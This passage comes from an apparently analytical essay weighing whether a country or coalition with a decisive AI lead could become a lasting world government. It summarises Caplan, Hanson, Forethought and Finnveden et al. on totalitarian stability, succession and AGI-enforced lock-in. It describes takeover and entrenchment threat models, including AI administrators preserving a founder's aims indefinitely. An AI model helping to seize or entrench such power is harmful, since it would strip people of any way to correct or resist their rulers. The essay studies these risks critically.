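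Other countries might also act before the lead became decisive. Forethought suggests that they could threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips, unless the leading country shared its model. Few projects could make advanced chips without other countries, because the factories and machines are spread across several of them. A nuclear power could also make a credible threat as long as the project didn't know how to disarm it. But its leaders would have to be willing to risk a war and recognise the danger early enough, and an AI that is about to become far more capable is much harder to recognise than an army massing at the border.

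A private company would have the most trouble becoming a world government, because its own state could watch it and take it over by force. A group of allied governments would have the least to fear from outsiders, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer hostile countries. Forethought still prefers such a coalition to a single country, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it, partly replacing the restraint that rival states have historically provided. Forethought also recommends giving countries outside the project large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, because they might steal the model or attack the project if they expected it to lead to a world government.

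In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib doubt that an early lead has to last. They point out that Rockefeller in oil and Carnegie in steel had huge head starts, but Standard Oil and U.S. Steel don't control those industries today. In a market, owners trade resources away and other people invent substitutes. If a company still becomes too powerful, the government can break it up, as it did Standard Oil.

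This is a good argument that monopolies don't last in a country with working courts and elections. It is much weaker for a project that can disarm governments, because nobody could then break it up. The project could also seize resources instead of trading for them. Anyone arguing that its lead would fade would have to show that other countries could still resist it.

### Would a state without rivals last?

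The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a totalitarian world state might last a very long time, though past totalitarian regimes didn't. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet and Chinese governments eased their repression after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan argues on Econlib (2005) that such a regime survives only if it can find successors who still believe in it. While it has freer rivals, it must either expose possible successors to outside influences that may weaken their belief or fall dangerously behind. A world state would have no rivals to keep up with, and its future leaders would see no example of a better system. In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, and admitted that this was partly guesswork.

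The Soviet Union fits the argument fairly well, since its last leader relaxed censorship and lost control. North Korea fits less well, because foreign influence doesn't always undermine a successor. Its current leader, Kim Jong Un, reportedly went to school in Switzerland but kept the system his grandfather had founded. The country did fall far behind South Korea, as Caplan's argument predicts for a state that shuts itself off.

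A world state would remove other checks on bad rulers. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual reasons totalitarian regimes collapse. A world state couldn't have foreign wars, so only resistance and failed succession would be left. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people couldn't escape its policies by moving abroad. However, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that permanent totalitarianism isn't particularly likely, because a regime would face serious technical problems and resistance from both its citizens and the rest of the world. Resistance from the rest of the world would help only until the regime had conquered it.

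AI might solve the succession problem. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions built on AGI could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps far longer. It examines four past sources of instability: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change that favours new values, and rebellion. A dominant state whose AI administrators never aged could be safe from all four, whether its constitution was tolerant or brutal.

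Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes one way to do this. A state gives an AGI the power to enforce its constitution and stores copies of that AGI in several places. Later AIs may change as they learn, so the state periodically reloads the original to check that they still follow the same aims. It would be as if American judges could ask James Madison what he meant by a clause in the Constitution.

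Storing the copies is relatively easy. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the state replaces any it loses at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But a flaw in the original would be in every copy, and a usurper who controlled the whole system could delete them all.

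Robin Hanson has a different worry, that a world government might rot, which he discusses in *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Software is one of his examples. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines and customers, parts that were once separate come to depend on one another, and each further change takes more work. Programmers can tidy up the structure for a while, but they almost always end up replacing a large system with a new one. Laws become tangled in a similar way, and Hanson gives the emperor Justinian's reform of Roman law as a rare example of a thorough cleanup.

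Competition deals with this problem by replacing whatever has rotted. Hanson cites research finding that industries innovate much less when very few firms dominate them. A world government would have nothing outside it to replace it. With less to fear from competitors, its officials would be freer to fight over money, suppress dissent and entrench themselves. Hanson thinks some of this could happen even without a world government, because national policymakers are already reluctant to depart from a global consensus on issues like medicine, finance and nuclear power.

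In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson thinks a world government built on today's methods probably wouldn't last long, but he worries that one run as a futarchy might. Futarchy is a system he favours, in which people choose the goals and betting markets help to choose the policies. A futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents content might be good at preventing rivals from emerging, even as humanity slowly shrank towards extinction.

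| | Why states weaken or fall | What rivals do | What could make a world state last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Successors lose faith in the system | Expose successors to other ideas | Reliable succession |
| Finnveden and colleagues | Outside intervention, death, changing values, rebellion | Bring states down by force | AI that keeps the same aims and prevents disruption |
| Hanson | Systems become tangled, and officials entrench themselves | Replace what has rotted | Much more competent government |

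Caplan, like Finnveden and colleagues, mostly attributes instability to leaders dying, successors wanting something different, and subjects rebelling. If decay comes from such turnover and conflicting aims, a world state should stay sound if its AI officials never die, never take bribes and all share the founder's aims. Hanson instead attributes decay to the absence of competition. If he is right, even this state's rules and software will become harder to change, and nobody outside will replace them.

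Past empires can't settle this, because even those with few rivals, such as Qing China, had human officials. Software is better evidence for Hanson, since a program can rot without having any aims. A perfect copy of an old program still works badly on new machines. But people wrote and patched those programs, and rewriting a large one took them years. AI that could rewrite the state's software quickly, and check each new version against the founder's aims, might remove much of this rot. The state would still have to find out which rules no longer work.

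Hanson and Caplan also disagree less about survival than they seem to, because a state can keep its aims while getting worse at achieving them. If an empire loses 0.5 percent of its remaining strength each year, as in the earlier example, a neighbour with a fifth of the empire's original strength would overtake it after about 321 years. If there were no neighbours and surveillance held the strongest rebels to 1 percent of the empire's original strength, it would last about 920 years. So Hanson could be right about the decay and Caplan about the lifespan. This calculation assumes that surveillance wouldn't decay too. If it did, rebels would probably grow stronger.

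A world state could try to replace outside competition with competition among its provinces. Hanson asks whether it would be enough to keep a global system simple and modular, with few parts depending on one another, but he doesn't answer. Human emperors had reason to fear a very successful province because its governor might rebel. If AI governors kept the ruler's aims, the ruler could safely let provinces try different methods and copy the best ones. The ruler would still have to decide what counted as success. If the ruler chose the wrong measure, bad methods could spread across the world, and no independent state would be left to show that another way worked better.
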